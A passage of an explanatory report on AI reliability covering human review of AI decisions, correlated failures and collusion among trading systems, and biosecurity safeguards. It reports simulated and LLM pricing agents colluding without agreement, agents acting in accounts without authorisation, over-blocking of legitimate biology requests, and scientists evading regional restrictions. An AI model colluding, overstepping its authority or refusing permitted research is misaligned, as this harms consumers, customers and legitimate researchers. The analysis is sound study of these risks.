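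Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the difference in timing explains the conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, so they may have become used to waiting for it to mark polyps. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any such habit may have faded. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it.

If it is right, occasional sessions without AI won't be enough to maintain doctors' skills, because the Polish doctors had such sessions and their skills still seemed to decline. Hospitals should also record how many polyps each doctor finds without AI.

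### People with AI compared with either alone

A person supervising an AI can do better than a person working alone but worse than the AI working unsupervised. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

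Vaccaro and colleagues describe two experiments in which the AI was equally accurate. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews, and in the other they identified birds. The table also includes a trial described by Sánchez, in which access to GPT-4 barely improved doctors' diagnostic reasoning.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
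| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnosing written cases | 74% | 92% | 76% |

People who were good at identifying birds could presumably tell when the AI was wrong, whereas people who could barely spot a fake review couldn't, so they overruled good advice as well as bad. Across the whole meta-analysis, human-AI combinations likewise outperformed both the person and the AI alone when the person was the better of the two, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is awkward for rules that require a human supervisor, because the case for using AI is often strongest where it outperforms people.

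The researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 420 papers. On average, people with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone, enough to move an average performer to about the 70th percentile. But they scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons could be used for this second figure, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. AI agents found the papers and extracted the results, and the researchers behind *AutoAnalysis* checked only 30 papers at each stage.

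These averages don't justify removing supervisors. The experiments usually count every error equally, but one fatal error by an AI may matter more than 20 trivial ones by its supervisor. The experiments also vary widely. Their most useful finding is that results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that dividing the work may not be the cause.

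### Better ways to use reviewers

One way to keep a reviewer's judgement independent is to have them give their own answer before they see the AI's. Suppose the bank's AI is wrong in 2% of cases, a loan officer is wrong in 5%, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 1,000 cases, both will be wrong in about one. They will disagree in about 68, which go to another officer. If that officer is also wrong 5% of the time, three or four of those 68 will be decided wrongly, for a total of four or five errors instead of the original eight.

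The calculation is optimistic because hard cases tend to mislead both people and AI. Still, there is good evidence that people and AI make usefully different mistakes. Groups combining the two were the most accurate in a comparison of more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written cases, according to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. But the officer's first answer has to count towards the decision. The ear clinicians and the cadets also answered before seeing the AI's advice, but they could then change their answers, and some abandoned correct ones. Independent opinions are also expensive because the bank has to pay someone to assess all 1,000 applications from scratch.

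A cheaper option is to review only uncertain cases. If the AI marks 100 of the 1,000 decisions as uncertain, the reviewer has nearly five minutes for each. Suppose those 100 contain 15 of the 20 errors and the reviewer catches 90% of them. Six or seven errors get through, slightly fewer than when the reviewer rushed through all 1,000 decisions. But if the AI is confident about most of its errors and the uncertain cases contain only five, 15 or 16 get through. The US Air Force's overconfident missile-finding program would have sent few of its mistakes to a reviewer. A bank that uses this method should also have someone check a random sample of the confident decisions.

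When an AI system makes 100,000 decisions a day, a second AI system could check them all and pass the suspicious ones to people. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports that an AI checker's evaluations of answers to patients' questions about surgery were close to doctors' evaluations. But an AI checker may be prone to the same errors as the system it checks, so its agreement is weaker evidence that a decision is correct than an independent person's agreement would be.

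Whichever method it chooses, the bank can measure how well its reviewers work by planting known errors among the real cases. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 46% and 72%. The bank can use this result, rather than reviewers' signatures, to judge how well cases are being checked and decide how many each person can handle.

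### Blame without control

A company can also use a supervisor mainly as someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, although it had cut the crew from two people to one and disabled the car's emergency braking whenever the computer was driving. The investigators also criticised the company for doing too little to prevent drivers from becoming complacent.

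Defenders of named supervisors reply that accountability still changes how people and firms behave. There is some evidence for this in individuals. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias seems to vary with how accountable people are. Evidence about firms is thinner. After the crash, Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months, and when it resumed, it put two people in each car and left emergency braking on. But the company was under pressure from regulators, investigators and the press, so these changes don't show that holding the driver responsible was enough.

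The reply therefore supports holding firms responsible more than it supports naming a supervisor. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, assigning responsibility requires being able to trace the system's behaviour to a person who understood it and could influence it. A loan officer with 29 seconds and a one-line summary doesn't meet that condition, but the manager who set the pace and chose the summary might. If the manager and the bank are liable for the errors that reviewers miss, they have a reason to hire more reviewers or let the software make fewer decisions.

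## Whether well-tested trading systems can fail together

A bank's reviewers see only that bank's decisions. If 20 banks use similar software, each may catch most of its own errors, yet all 20 may still sell the same bonds in the same minute. This would be a correlated failure, in which many systems go wrong at once because they share a model, data or a trigger. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks, organisations that had little in common except a supplier. In financial markets the damage can spread further, because a fall in prices also hurts firms that use different software.

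### How automated trading works

An exchange keeps a list of offers to buy and sell each share, and matches a buyer with a seller when their prices meet. Suppose a pension fund wants to sell a million shares. Offering them all at once would drive the price down, so its broker uses a program that sells a few hundred at a time. Many of the buyers are market makers, firms whose programs constantly offer to buy and to sell, and which earn the small difference between the two prices. Other programs read prices and perhaps news, forecast where the price is going, choose how much to trade, check the order against the firm's limits and send it, often in less than a thousandth of a second.

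Firms have used machine learning for years to make such forecasts and to reduce the cost of large orders. Language models are newer, and trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, according to Breeden's *Agents of change* (2026). In a global survey of firms across finance, about 21% had moved AI agents beyond the pilot stage. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* suggests that these are mostly young technology firms using specialised products for repeatable tasks.

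Breeden expects agents to go on to devise and carry out trading strategies. In shopping and payments, agents have mostly made recommendations and left people to pay, but technology firms and merchants are working to automate payment too. A bank customer could then have one agent that books holidays and moves savings.

### Two failures before modern AI

On 6 May 2010 an American fund manager set a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures, contracts whose value follows a share index. The program's target was 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Many market makers stopped trading, and at its lowest point the Dow Jones index was down about 9% on the day. Prices began to recover after an automatic five-second pause in futures trading, and most of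 the loss was gone within half an hour. Prosecutors later also blamed a British trader for placing large orders that he meant to cancel.

The selling program in this "flash crash" followed its user's instructions. Testing that program alone would probably have revealed nothing wrong, because the trouble came from how other programs reacted to it.

Knight Capital's loss in August 2012 was a more ordinary failure. Its engineers installed new trading software on seven of eight servers, and the eighth ran old code that kept sending orders. Staff then removed the new software from the other seven, which made the problem worse. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes and soon had to merge with a competitor. Better testing and a quicker way to stop trading would have saved Knight.

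American regulators responded to the flash crash by pausing trading in any share whose price moves too far too fast. They also tightened the circuit breakers that halt the whole stock market. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7%, and again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. Since 2011 brokers have had to check orders against preset limits before sending them, and Knight was the first firm the regulator punished for breaking this rule. European Union rules that took effect in 2018 require firms to test their trading algorithms and to be able to cancel all their orders at once.

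### Selling at the same time

Suppose 20 firms each have a trading system that gives a false signal to sell on 5% of days. On average, one of the 20 sells by mistake each day, which hardly moves the market. The danger is a day when 15 or more sell by mistake, and the chance of that depends almost entirely on what the systems have in common.

| What the 20 firms share | Chance that 15 or more sell by mistake on a given day | How often |
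|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 4 in 10 million billion | Less than once in the age of the universe |
| Four models, each used by five firms | About 1 in 2,000 | Every eight years or so |
| Different models, but one news source | About 1 in 100 | Two or three times a year |
| One model | 1 in 20 | About once a month |

The third row assumes that on 1% of days the news source carries a false story that gives each system a 90% chance of selling. Other false signals are slightly rarer, so each firm's total stays at 5%. In a similar case in 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and American shares briefly lost about $136 billion in value. Using different models therefore doesn't protect firms that all rely on the same source.

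Each firm has the same 5% error rate in every row, so a regulator who tested the firms one at a time would get the same 20 results whether the market was safe or expected to crash every month.

The false signals do damage if the firms sell more than others are ready to buy. Suppose each sells £50 million of a bond, and the market can absorb £300 million a day without much change in price. One firm's mistake would barely move the price, but 15 firms would try to sell £750 million. The price falls, and funds that trade with borrowed money may then have to sell as well. Suppose one such fund owns £1 billion of bonds, owes £900 million, and must keep its holdings to at most ten times its own money. If the price falls 2%, its bonds are worth £980 million and its own money shrinks from £100 million to £80 million. It can now hold only £800 million of bonds, so it has to sell £180 million. That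 pushes the price down again, and the same rule forces other funds to sell.

Markets already behave this way without AI agents. In its July 2026 stability report, the Bank of England noted that a small number of hedge funds were using borrowed money and similar strategies to trade many countries' government bonds. When war broke out in the Middle East, those funds tried to cut their borrowing, which made British bond prices move further. The Bank of England believes the same thing contributed to a rise in French government borrowing costs later in the year, though little of this spread to other markets.

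AI could make such overlaps more common. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that traders using a few AI models trained on overlapping data might react to news in similar ways. He added that a shared flaw or manipulated inputs could then disrupt markets more widely, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs as ECB Flags* (2026). Breeden thinks the effect would be worse if the agents' objectives also drifted from what their owners or the public wanted.

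The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 76% of financial firms use OpenAI's models. That makes it plausible that well-tested trading systems could fail together, but it doesn't measure how similarly the firms trade. Two funds can use the same model to summarise the same speech by a central banker, then trade in opposite directions because one is betting on next week and the other on next year.

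If several market makers depended on one company's model, an outage might also make them all stop quoting prices at once. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* that trading in American shares fell while ChatGPT was unavailable. Investors were presumably using it for research, so an outage that stopped autonomous traders could have a larger effect.

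### Collusion without an agreement

Programs that learn by trial and error can also come to act together in a way that makes all their owners money. Suppose two traders each discover that a share priced at £10 is really worth £11. Every 10,000 shares they buy in total raises the price by 10p, and for simplicity both pay the final price.

| What they do | Shares bought | Final price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
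| Compete | About 33,300 each | £10.67 | £11,100 each |
| Both hold back | 25,000 each | £10.50 | £12,500 each |
| One holds back, one doesn't | 25,000 and 37,500 | £10.63 | £9,400 and £14,100 |

Both traders do better if they both hold back than if they compete, but each could gain by buying more while the other holds back. Human traders who agreed to hold back would normally be breaking the law, but a program could learn to do it without an agreement. It might buy cautiously as long as the price suggests that its rival is doing the same, and buy heavily for a while if the price jumps. A rival that bought more to gain £1,600 would soon lose more than that during the heavy buying, and would learn to hold back.

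Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji (2025) found this behaviour in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. They simulated a market with informed traders, uninformed investors whose orders were partly random, and a market maker who set prices. Each informed trader was a simple learning program that tried different order sizes and favoured those that had earned most. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate, yet they earned more than competing traders would have.

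The researchers measured profits on a scale from 0 for full competition to 1 for a perfect cartel. In the example above, traders earning £12,150 each would score about 0.75, because they would have captured three-quarters of the £1,400 difference between competitive and cartel profits.

The programs reached high profits in two ways, each under different conditions. In one, they punished rivals that stopped cooperating. This happened only when there was little random trading and prices were slow to reflect information, because otherwise a program couldn't distinguish a price jump caused by its rival from one caused by chance.

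When random trading was heavy or prices were efficient, the programs still limited their trading, but because of a flaw in how they learned. A program that happened to lose money on a large order would lower its estimate of how profitable large orders were and stop placing them, even if they were profitable on average. It then had no new results to correct the estimate, just as a bank that refuses everyone its software rejects never learns which of them would have repaid. All the programs learned in the same way, so they all became too cautious. The researchers call this "artificial stupidity".

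In both cases the programs profit at outsiders' expense. Prices reflect less of what informed traders know, and trading becomes more expensive for other people. Competition law is hard to apply because authorities usually look for an agreement, and here there isn't one. A firm's own tests wouldn't reveal the problem either, because they would show a profitable program that broke no rule.

It is much less clear that this happens in real markets. The simulated programs had a very long time to learn in a market that never changed, while real traders face many competitors whose strategies change often. Timid trading also seems easy to disrupt, since any firm with a better learning method could profit by placing the large orders that the others avoid. A group that punishes those orders would be harder to disrupt.

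Two studies of retail pricing make the danger more credible. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices for competing products. The models quickly settled on high prices without the long training that simpler programs need, and harmless-looking changes to their instructions affected how high the prices went. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German filling stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, their profit margins rose only if both had adopted it. The effect is no longer confined to simulations, but it may not carry over to financial markets, which have more competitors and faster-changing prices than a town with two filling stations.

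### Faster runs on banks

Banks lend out or invest most of the money that customers deposit, so even a healthy bank can't repay everyone at once and relies on most customers leaving their money where it is. In 2008 customers of Washington Mutual withdrew about $17 billion in ten days, around a tenth of its deposits. In March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day, about a quarter of its deposits, and had asked for another $100 billion by the next morning. By then, mobile banking and group chats had made it possible for customers to join a bank run from their offices.

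AI agents could shorten the process further. Barr described agents that notice a better interest rate or signs of strain at a bank and move their owners' deposits automatically. Suppose a bank has £10 billion in deposits and £1.5 billion in cash, and can raise another £1 billion a day by borrowing against its investments. If worried customers withdraw £500 million a day for six days, the bank pays them all and ends with more cash than it started with. If the same customers, no more worried than before, have agents that withdraw the £3 billion in an hour, the bank runs out of cash halfway through.

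Deposit insurance offers only limited protection against bank runs when AI agents manage people's savings. An insured customer has no reason to flee a weak bank, but an agent told to find the best interest rate might still move the money. Agents watching the same rates could drain deposits from a bank that nobody thought was in trouble. In normal times, moving money to get better rates would be good for savers, because banks would have to pay more to keep them.

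Bankers have practical reasons to doubt that such runs will happen soon. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, points to technical hurdles and customers' inertia. Business Quarter reported that some institutions have also restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts. The inertia seems less reassuring than the technical hurdles, since people leave money in poor accounts largely because moving it is tedious, and an agent would do that work for them. Barr said that major banks had already found agents trying to act in retail accounts without proof that the customer had authorised them.

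### What central banks said in 2026

Early in the year, members of Parliament on the Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that Breeden disagreed in a letter to the committee. She said the Bank was running simulations and analysing scenarios, including tests for herding among trading agents.

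Regulators have mostly asked whether each firm can use its models well. In her June speech to a European Central Bank forum in Portugal, Breeden argued that they must also ask whether the financial system can observe and contain what those models do together. She called cyberattacks her "most proximate" concern and wanted authorities to prepare for disruption at many firms at once.

In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee still judged that agents had a limited role in the functions the financial system depends on. It wanted safeguards to grow as firms gave agents more authority and independence. The committee also raised unsettled questions about who is liable and who pays compensation when an agent's transaction goes wrong. Jonathan Hall, who in his 2024 speech had imagined a trading system that profits from turmoil, warned that month that autonomous traders could collude, increase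 volatility and leave fewer willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

Barr discussed similar risks four days later in Milan, including herding, manipulation by self-learning algorithms, collusion and faster bank runs. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that 87% of respondents to a Federal Reserve survey published just before the speech named AI as a significant risk to the financial system. But they mentioned cyberattacks, complicated borrowing by AI companies and a possible fall in AI shares, so their answers are weak evidence of concern about trading agents. Barr also said that traders weren't yet widely using generative AI to trade autonomously.

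The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, addressed AI at the level of individual firms. In June it proposed 12 practices for financial institutions, ranging from board oversight to problems specific to AI agents, according to XBRL International's *FSB consults on responsible AI adoption in finance* (2026). FSB (2026) asked respondents whether the practices were flexible enough for newer kinds of AI and accepted comments until 22 July. It planned to publish a final report later in the year.

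Such practices could well have saved Knight Capital. They would help less if 15 sound firms all sold at once, because a firm can follow all 12 practices without knowing what model its competitors use. The Board can't be expected to solve this by asking more of each firm. Someone has to compare the firms with one another, and only regulators can see enough of them to do that.

### Whether AI might make markets more varied

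Traders have good reason not to copy each other, because if everyone buys a share on the same signal, the price rises before most of them can profit. A fund therefore gains by using data that others lack or by training a model to look for different signals. Cheaper AI could also let small firms develop strategies that only large ones could once afford. Human traders also herd when they are frightened, so a market of slightly similar programs might be calmer than a market of people.

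An experiment by two Federal Reserve economists, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee (2025), supports part of this argument. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, they replaced the people in a well-known study of herding with language models. Each participant received some private information about an asset's value and could also see what others had done. The models relied on their own information more than people had, and so followed the crowd less. However, when the researchers told the models to maximise profit, they could get the models to herd in situations where following others was profitable.

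This result is encouraging about one cause of herding, but the experiment gave each participant different private information. Funds that ask the same model to interpret the same announcement may all receive the same answer and sell together, even if none of them is copying the others.

The incentive to be different also has limits, because a fund can't see whether its rivals' models have the same weakness as its own, and may find out only during a crisis. Before August 2007 many hedge funds believed that their computer-driven strategies were distinctive. That month they lost heavily within days of each other, apparently because one fund's sales hurt others that owned the same shares.

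Sceptics have a stronger argument when they say that AI agents do little autonomous trading, since the Bank of England and Barr agree. A serious correlated failure caused by such agents therefore seems unlikely in the next few months. It may not stay unlikely over the next few years, because firms are quickly giving agents more freedom. The low near-term risk gives regulators time to collect evidence before they restrict anything.

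### Ways to limit the damage

Circuit breakers give people time to find out whether a signal was false. During the pandemic panic of March 2020, American exchanges halted trading four times and reopened each time without the market breaking down. In January 2016, China introduced a breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%, but investors seem to have rushed to sell before the market closed, and the authorities abandoned the scheme after four days. AI agents that all took the threshold into account might rush to sell in the same way, only faster. Halts are also harder to arrange for government bonds, because investors mostly trade them through dealers in many separate deals. This gap matters when hedge funds are using similar strategies in those bonds.

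A kill switch stops one firm's system, which was what Knight Capital needed, but it works less well if many firms use it at once. When market makers switch off together, as they did in the flash crash, nobody is left to buy. Breeden has suggested studying a market-wide kill switch that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Limiting trading is probably more useful than stopping it, since a system that can still reduce its risk but can't increase it does less harm than one that stops trading altogether.

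Developers could also put public goals into an agent's objective. Hall's proposal to train trading systems on the rule book was one version of this, and Breeden wants simulations to test whether it would work. An agent might subtract a fraction of the harm its trade would do to others from its expected profit. Suppose a sale would earn £1 million and cost everyone else £4 million. An agent that counts a fifth of that harm subtracts £800,000 and still sells, while one that counts half subtracts £2 million and doesn't sell.

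The £4 million is hard to estimate because the harm depends on what everyone else is about to do. A firm that was the only one to adopt such an objective would also lose profits to its competitors. Regulators could require every firm to adopt one, but if they prescribed a single formula, all the agents might stop trading at the same moment. Regulators would do better to set a limit on harm and let firms meet it in different ways.

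System-wide simulation could show which of these measures is worth having, though it doesn't stop a crisis itself. The Bank of England already runs multi-round exercises in which real firms report how they would respond to a shock, learn how the others responded, and then respond again. AI agents could go through many more rounds than people have time for.

The most relevant attempt is Project Logos, which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, launched in June 2026 with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Language models act as portfolio managers in a simulated market, and researchers compare their decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the researchers mainly observe how the models interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints over time. The BIS says they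 also want to find out what makes decisions more or less alike, whether stress amplifies the effect, and which interventions change it.

The project has not yet reported results. Its comparison with fixed rules will matter as much as the models' own record, because managers following similar rules can also herd. The results will also depend heavily on the design. Researchers will probably find more herding if they give every model the same instructions than they would in a market where each firm writes its own. A portfolio manager who makes decisions over days faces different problems from a market maker who makes thousands a second, so a simulation in which portfolio managers trade without turmoil wouldn't show that market makers are safe.

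The obvious remedy for bank runs is to slow large automated withdrawals. A bank could require the customer to confirm any transfer above a certain amount, or delay it overnight. This would give the bank in the earlier example time to raise cash, but it would also stop a customer's agent from completing a house purchase on time. To apply such a rule, the bank needs to know which agent is making a request, for whom, and with what authority. These checks are worthwhile anyway because they also protect customers from fraud.

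### Data that could settle the question

Regulators could measure herding by running 20 firms' real trading systems through the same 1,000 simulated days. If all the systems relied on one model with a 5% error rate, 15 or more would sell by mistake on about 50 of those days. If they had nothing in common, there would be no such days. Four shared models would be harder to detect, because the test would have only about a 38% chance of producing even one such day. Comparing the firms in pairs would work better, because two systems that shared a model would both sell by mistake on about 50 days, compared with two or three for unrelated systems. The firms would need to reveal their strategies only to the regulator, not to each other.

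The simulated days would have to include false news, missing data and a supplier's outage, since systems that differ on quiet days may react alike to a shock. Regulators could check the results against real trading. British and European firms already have to tell regulators which algorithm was behind each trade. If they also had to name the AI model and version behind that algorithm, regulators could see whether firms with the same model trade alike, and whether the similarity increases when prices fall.

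Collusion would produce different evidence. If the gap between buying and selling prices widened after several market makers adopted learning programs, but not after only one did, that would resemble the pattern at the German filling stations. Regulators could then check how rivals respond when one firm starts offering better prices. If the rivals briefly compete hard and then all return to the wider gap together, the programs have probably learned to punish competition.

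For deposit withdrawals, the most useful figure would be the share of each bank's deposits that agents can move without asking the customer. If it is 1%, the bank in the earlier example faces a sudden withdrawal of at most £100 million, which it can easily pay. At 15%, the agents could withdraw all its cash before its staff had time to meet.

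## Whether safeguards against biological misuse obstruct legitimate research

In biotechnology, the most serious worry is that someone will deliberately use a reliable AI system to cause harm. A company that uses AI to develop drugs has to trust that the molecules and findings it gets are sound, while everyone else has to trust that the same AI won't help someone make a biological weapon. Making the AI more reliable doesn't prevent misuse, because a model that gives a vaccine developer good advice could give an attacker equally good advice.

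### One AI-designed drug

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine's software compared data from diseased and healthy tissue, ranked proteins by how likely they were to drive the scarring, and picked out one called TNIK. A second program proposed molecules that might block TNIK, and chemists made and tested the most promising. *AI Meets IPF*, the developers' account, describes rentosertib as the first drug with both an AI-discovered target and an AI-discovered design to show promise in a Phase IIa trial, an early test in patients.

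Patients who took 60 mg of rentosertib a day could breathe out 98.4 mL more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 mL less, according to MedPath's *AI-Discovered Drug Rentosertib Shows Promising Phase IIa Results for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*. But the trial had only 71 patients, about 18 in each of these two groups, and the groups' margins of error overlapped. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reported that the data on quality of life were "largely inconclusive" and that the investigators called for longer and larger trials.

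In September 2026, *AI-Designed Drug Makes Patients' Blood Look Biologically Younger, Study Shows* (Öz, 2026) reported a further result: six computer models that estimate biological age from blood proteins all scored the patients as younger after treatment. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because blood proteins from the same few patients could mislead all six. A younger score also may not mean a longer life.

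Insilico began a Phase III trial of an AI-developed drug in July 2026. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said the drug would be "the first and only of its kind" if it beat standard treatment and changed the course of the disease (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

Any drug entering human trials is likely to fail. About 70% of drugs pass Phase I, 33% pass Phase II and 25% to 30% pass Phase III, according to FDA figures quoted in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. At those rates, about six in every 100 drugs that enter human trials pass all three phases. As of October 2026, the FDA had approved no AI-discovered drug. The closest to approval, zasocitinib, is due for a decision in early 2027, but whether it counts as AI-discovered is disputed because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

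AI seems to help more with some phases of drug trials than with others. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the AI-discovered molecules that had finished early trials. Between 80% and 90% had passed Phase I, which mainly tests safety, but only about 40% had passed Phase II, close to the industry's usual rate. The samples were small, but the pattern makes sense because developers can train software on millions of measurements of how molecules behave in a test tube. They have far fewer records of what happens to sick people when a drug blocks a particular protein for a year, so they still need trials to find out.

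### AI evidence in drug applications

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, doesn't cover drug discovery, as the law firm Hogan Lovells notes in *FDA unveils long-awaited guidance on AI use*. A company therefore has to show that rentosertib works, without having to justify the software used to discover it.

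The draft applies when an AI model produces some of the evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Suppose a drug occasionally causes a fatal reaction, and a company wants to use a model to decide which patients can go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital. The company would follow seven steps, which the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) describes: state the question, define the model's exact job, judge the risk, plan tests, run them, record the results, and decide whether the model is good enough for that job. The risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how bad a mistake would be. This model would need strong evidence, because nothing else would catch its mistakes and a mistake could kill a patient.

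Nearly two years later, the FDA hasn't finalised this guidance. In July 2026, its drug centre's agenda included AI alongside dozens of other planned documents, according to RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*. Turnover among senior staff has made the timing uncertain (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*). The delay matters less for patients than it might seem, because a drug still has to pass its trials.

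### Layers of protection against misuse

AI developers and DNA suppliers use several layers of safeguards to try to stop people from making pathogens with AI, a risk that clinical trials can't address. Each layer affects different people.

One safeguard is to leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. Some developers of models trained on DNA instead of text have left out data on viruses, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). This inconveniences virologists, and the safeguard may fail if outsiders can download the model and train it further on public data. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wants the riskiest data to be available to legitimate researchers but not to anonymous users.

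Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests and add separate filters that check questions and answers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent blocked questions to a weaker model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The company also monitors use after the fact.

Verified access lets approved researchers avoid some safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

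As a last layer of protection outside the AI, companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who is buying. This works whichever model the customer used, and it doesn't interfere with someone who only wants a question answered. The physician Céline Gounder warns in *Anthropic report* (2026) that both DNA screening and the federal rules on risky research have gaps.

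### Counting wrongly blocked requests

Suppose a model receives 10 million biology requests and one in 100,000 is malicious. That makes 100 malicious requests and almost 10 million legitimate ones. A filter that blocks only 0.1% of the legitimate requests will block about 10,000 of them. Even if it catches every malicious request, it blocks about 100 legitimate ones for each malicious one. If it catches 80% of the malicious requests, that number rises to about 125.

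Wrongly blocking about 100 legitimate requests for each malicious one stopped could still be worthwhile. If each wrongful block wastes ten minutes, stopping one malicious request takes up about 17 hours of other people's time.

The blocks mostly affect a small group of people. If all 10,000 blocks fall on the 1% of requests that come from scientists studying dangerous microbes, one in ten of their requests is blocked. An AI agent that had to make 20 such requests would avoid a block only about 12% of the time.

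Anthropic said at the June launch that Fable 5's safeguards were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average includes sessions unrelated to biology, such as coding or holiday planning, so it is a poor guide for biologists. The next day The News International's *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026) described the model's refusals. In August Anthropic cut its biology blocks by about 85% but kept barring dual-use work, meaning work that could help or harm, in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). In the example, such a cut would leave 15 wrongful blocks for each malicious request, provided the filter still caught every malicious request. It would help drug developers less, because they need toxicology to find out whether a molecule damages the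 liver.

### How much models help novices

Anthropic's assessments of its models have become more worrying. When it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added protections against weapons-related help as a precaution. In 2026, according to the summary in *CB Threat Models*, it judged that Claude Mythos Preview could probably give significant help to people with basic technical training. It still called the risk of catastrophe "very low but not negligible". Both judgements can be right, since very few people want to make such weapons and most of them would fail even with help.

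Controlled studies show that language models can greatly improve people's performance on computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices worked on problems that took up to 13 hours. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also outscored experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, a pattern also seen when members of the public used chatbots for medical advice.

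The gains were much smaller at the laboratory bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports an eight-week trial in which novices were randomly given either language models or only the internet to attempt five tasks modelled on virology work. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The group with language models did somewhat better on most individual tasks. Overall, the data were compatible with a success rate anywhere from 26% lower to 2.6 times as high with language models.

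Written answers can't give a novice manual skill, which probably explains much of the difference between the studies. But the bench trial used models that are now more than a year old, and its result is too imprecise to rule out that even those models provide a dangerous amount of help. Laboratory skill may also become less of a barrier as machines do more of the work. OpenAI's GPT-5 has already directed an automated laboratory in testing more than 36,000 protein-making mixtures, with people only preparing and handling supplies.

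Some experts still find the models' answers alarming. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested a chatbot for safety, said it volunteered dangerous ideas he hadn't asked for, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). The chatbot's developer added safeguards, but Relman considered them insufficient. An expert's alarm is good evidence that a filter failed, but it doesn't show as clearly that a novice could have used the answer.

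Scientists, as well as novices, may be a concern. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported weapons development. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) notes that they used older or smaller models than Fable and Mythos. The scientists had got around Anthropic's regional restrictions and hidden the purpose of their work, but the company was unsure what they intended, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. One had wanted help with a grant application. Verified access wouldn't have excluded these users if it only confirmed that they were scientists. A company would also have to examine the institution and the project.

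### What researchers run into

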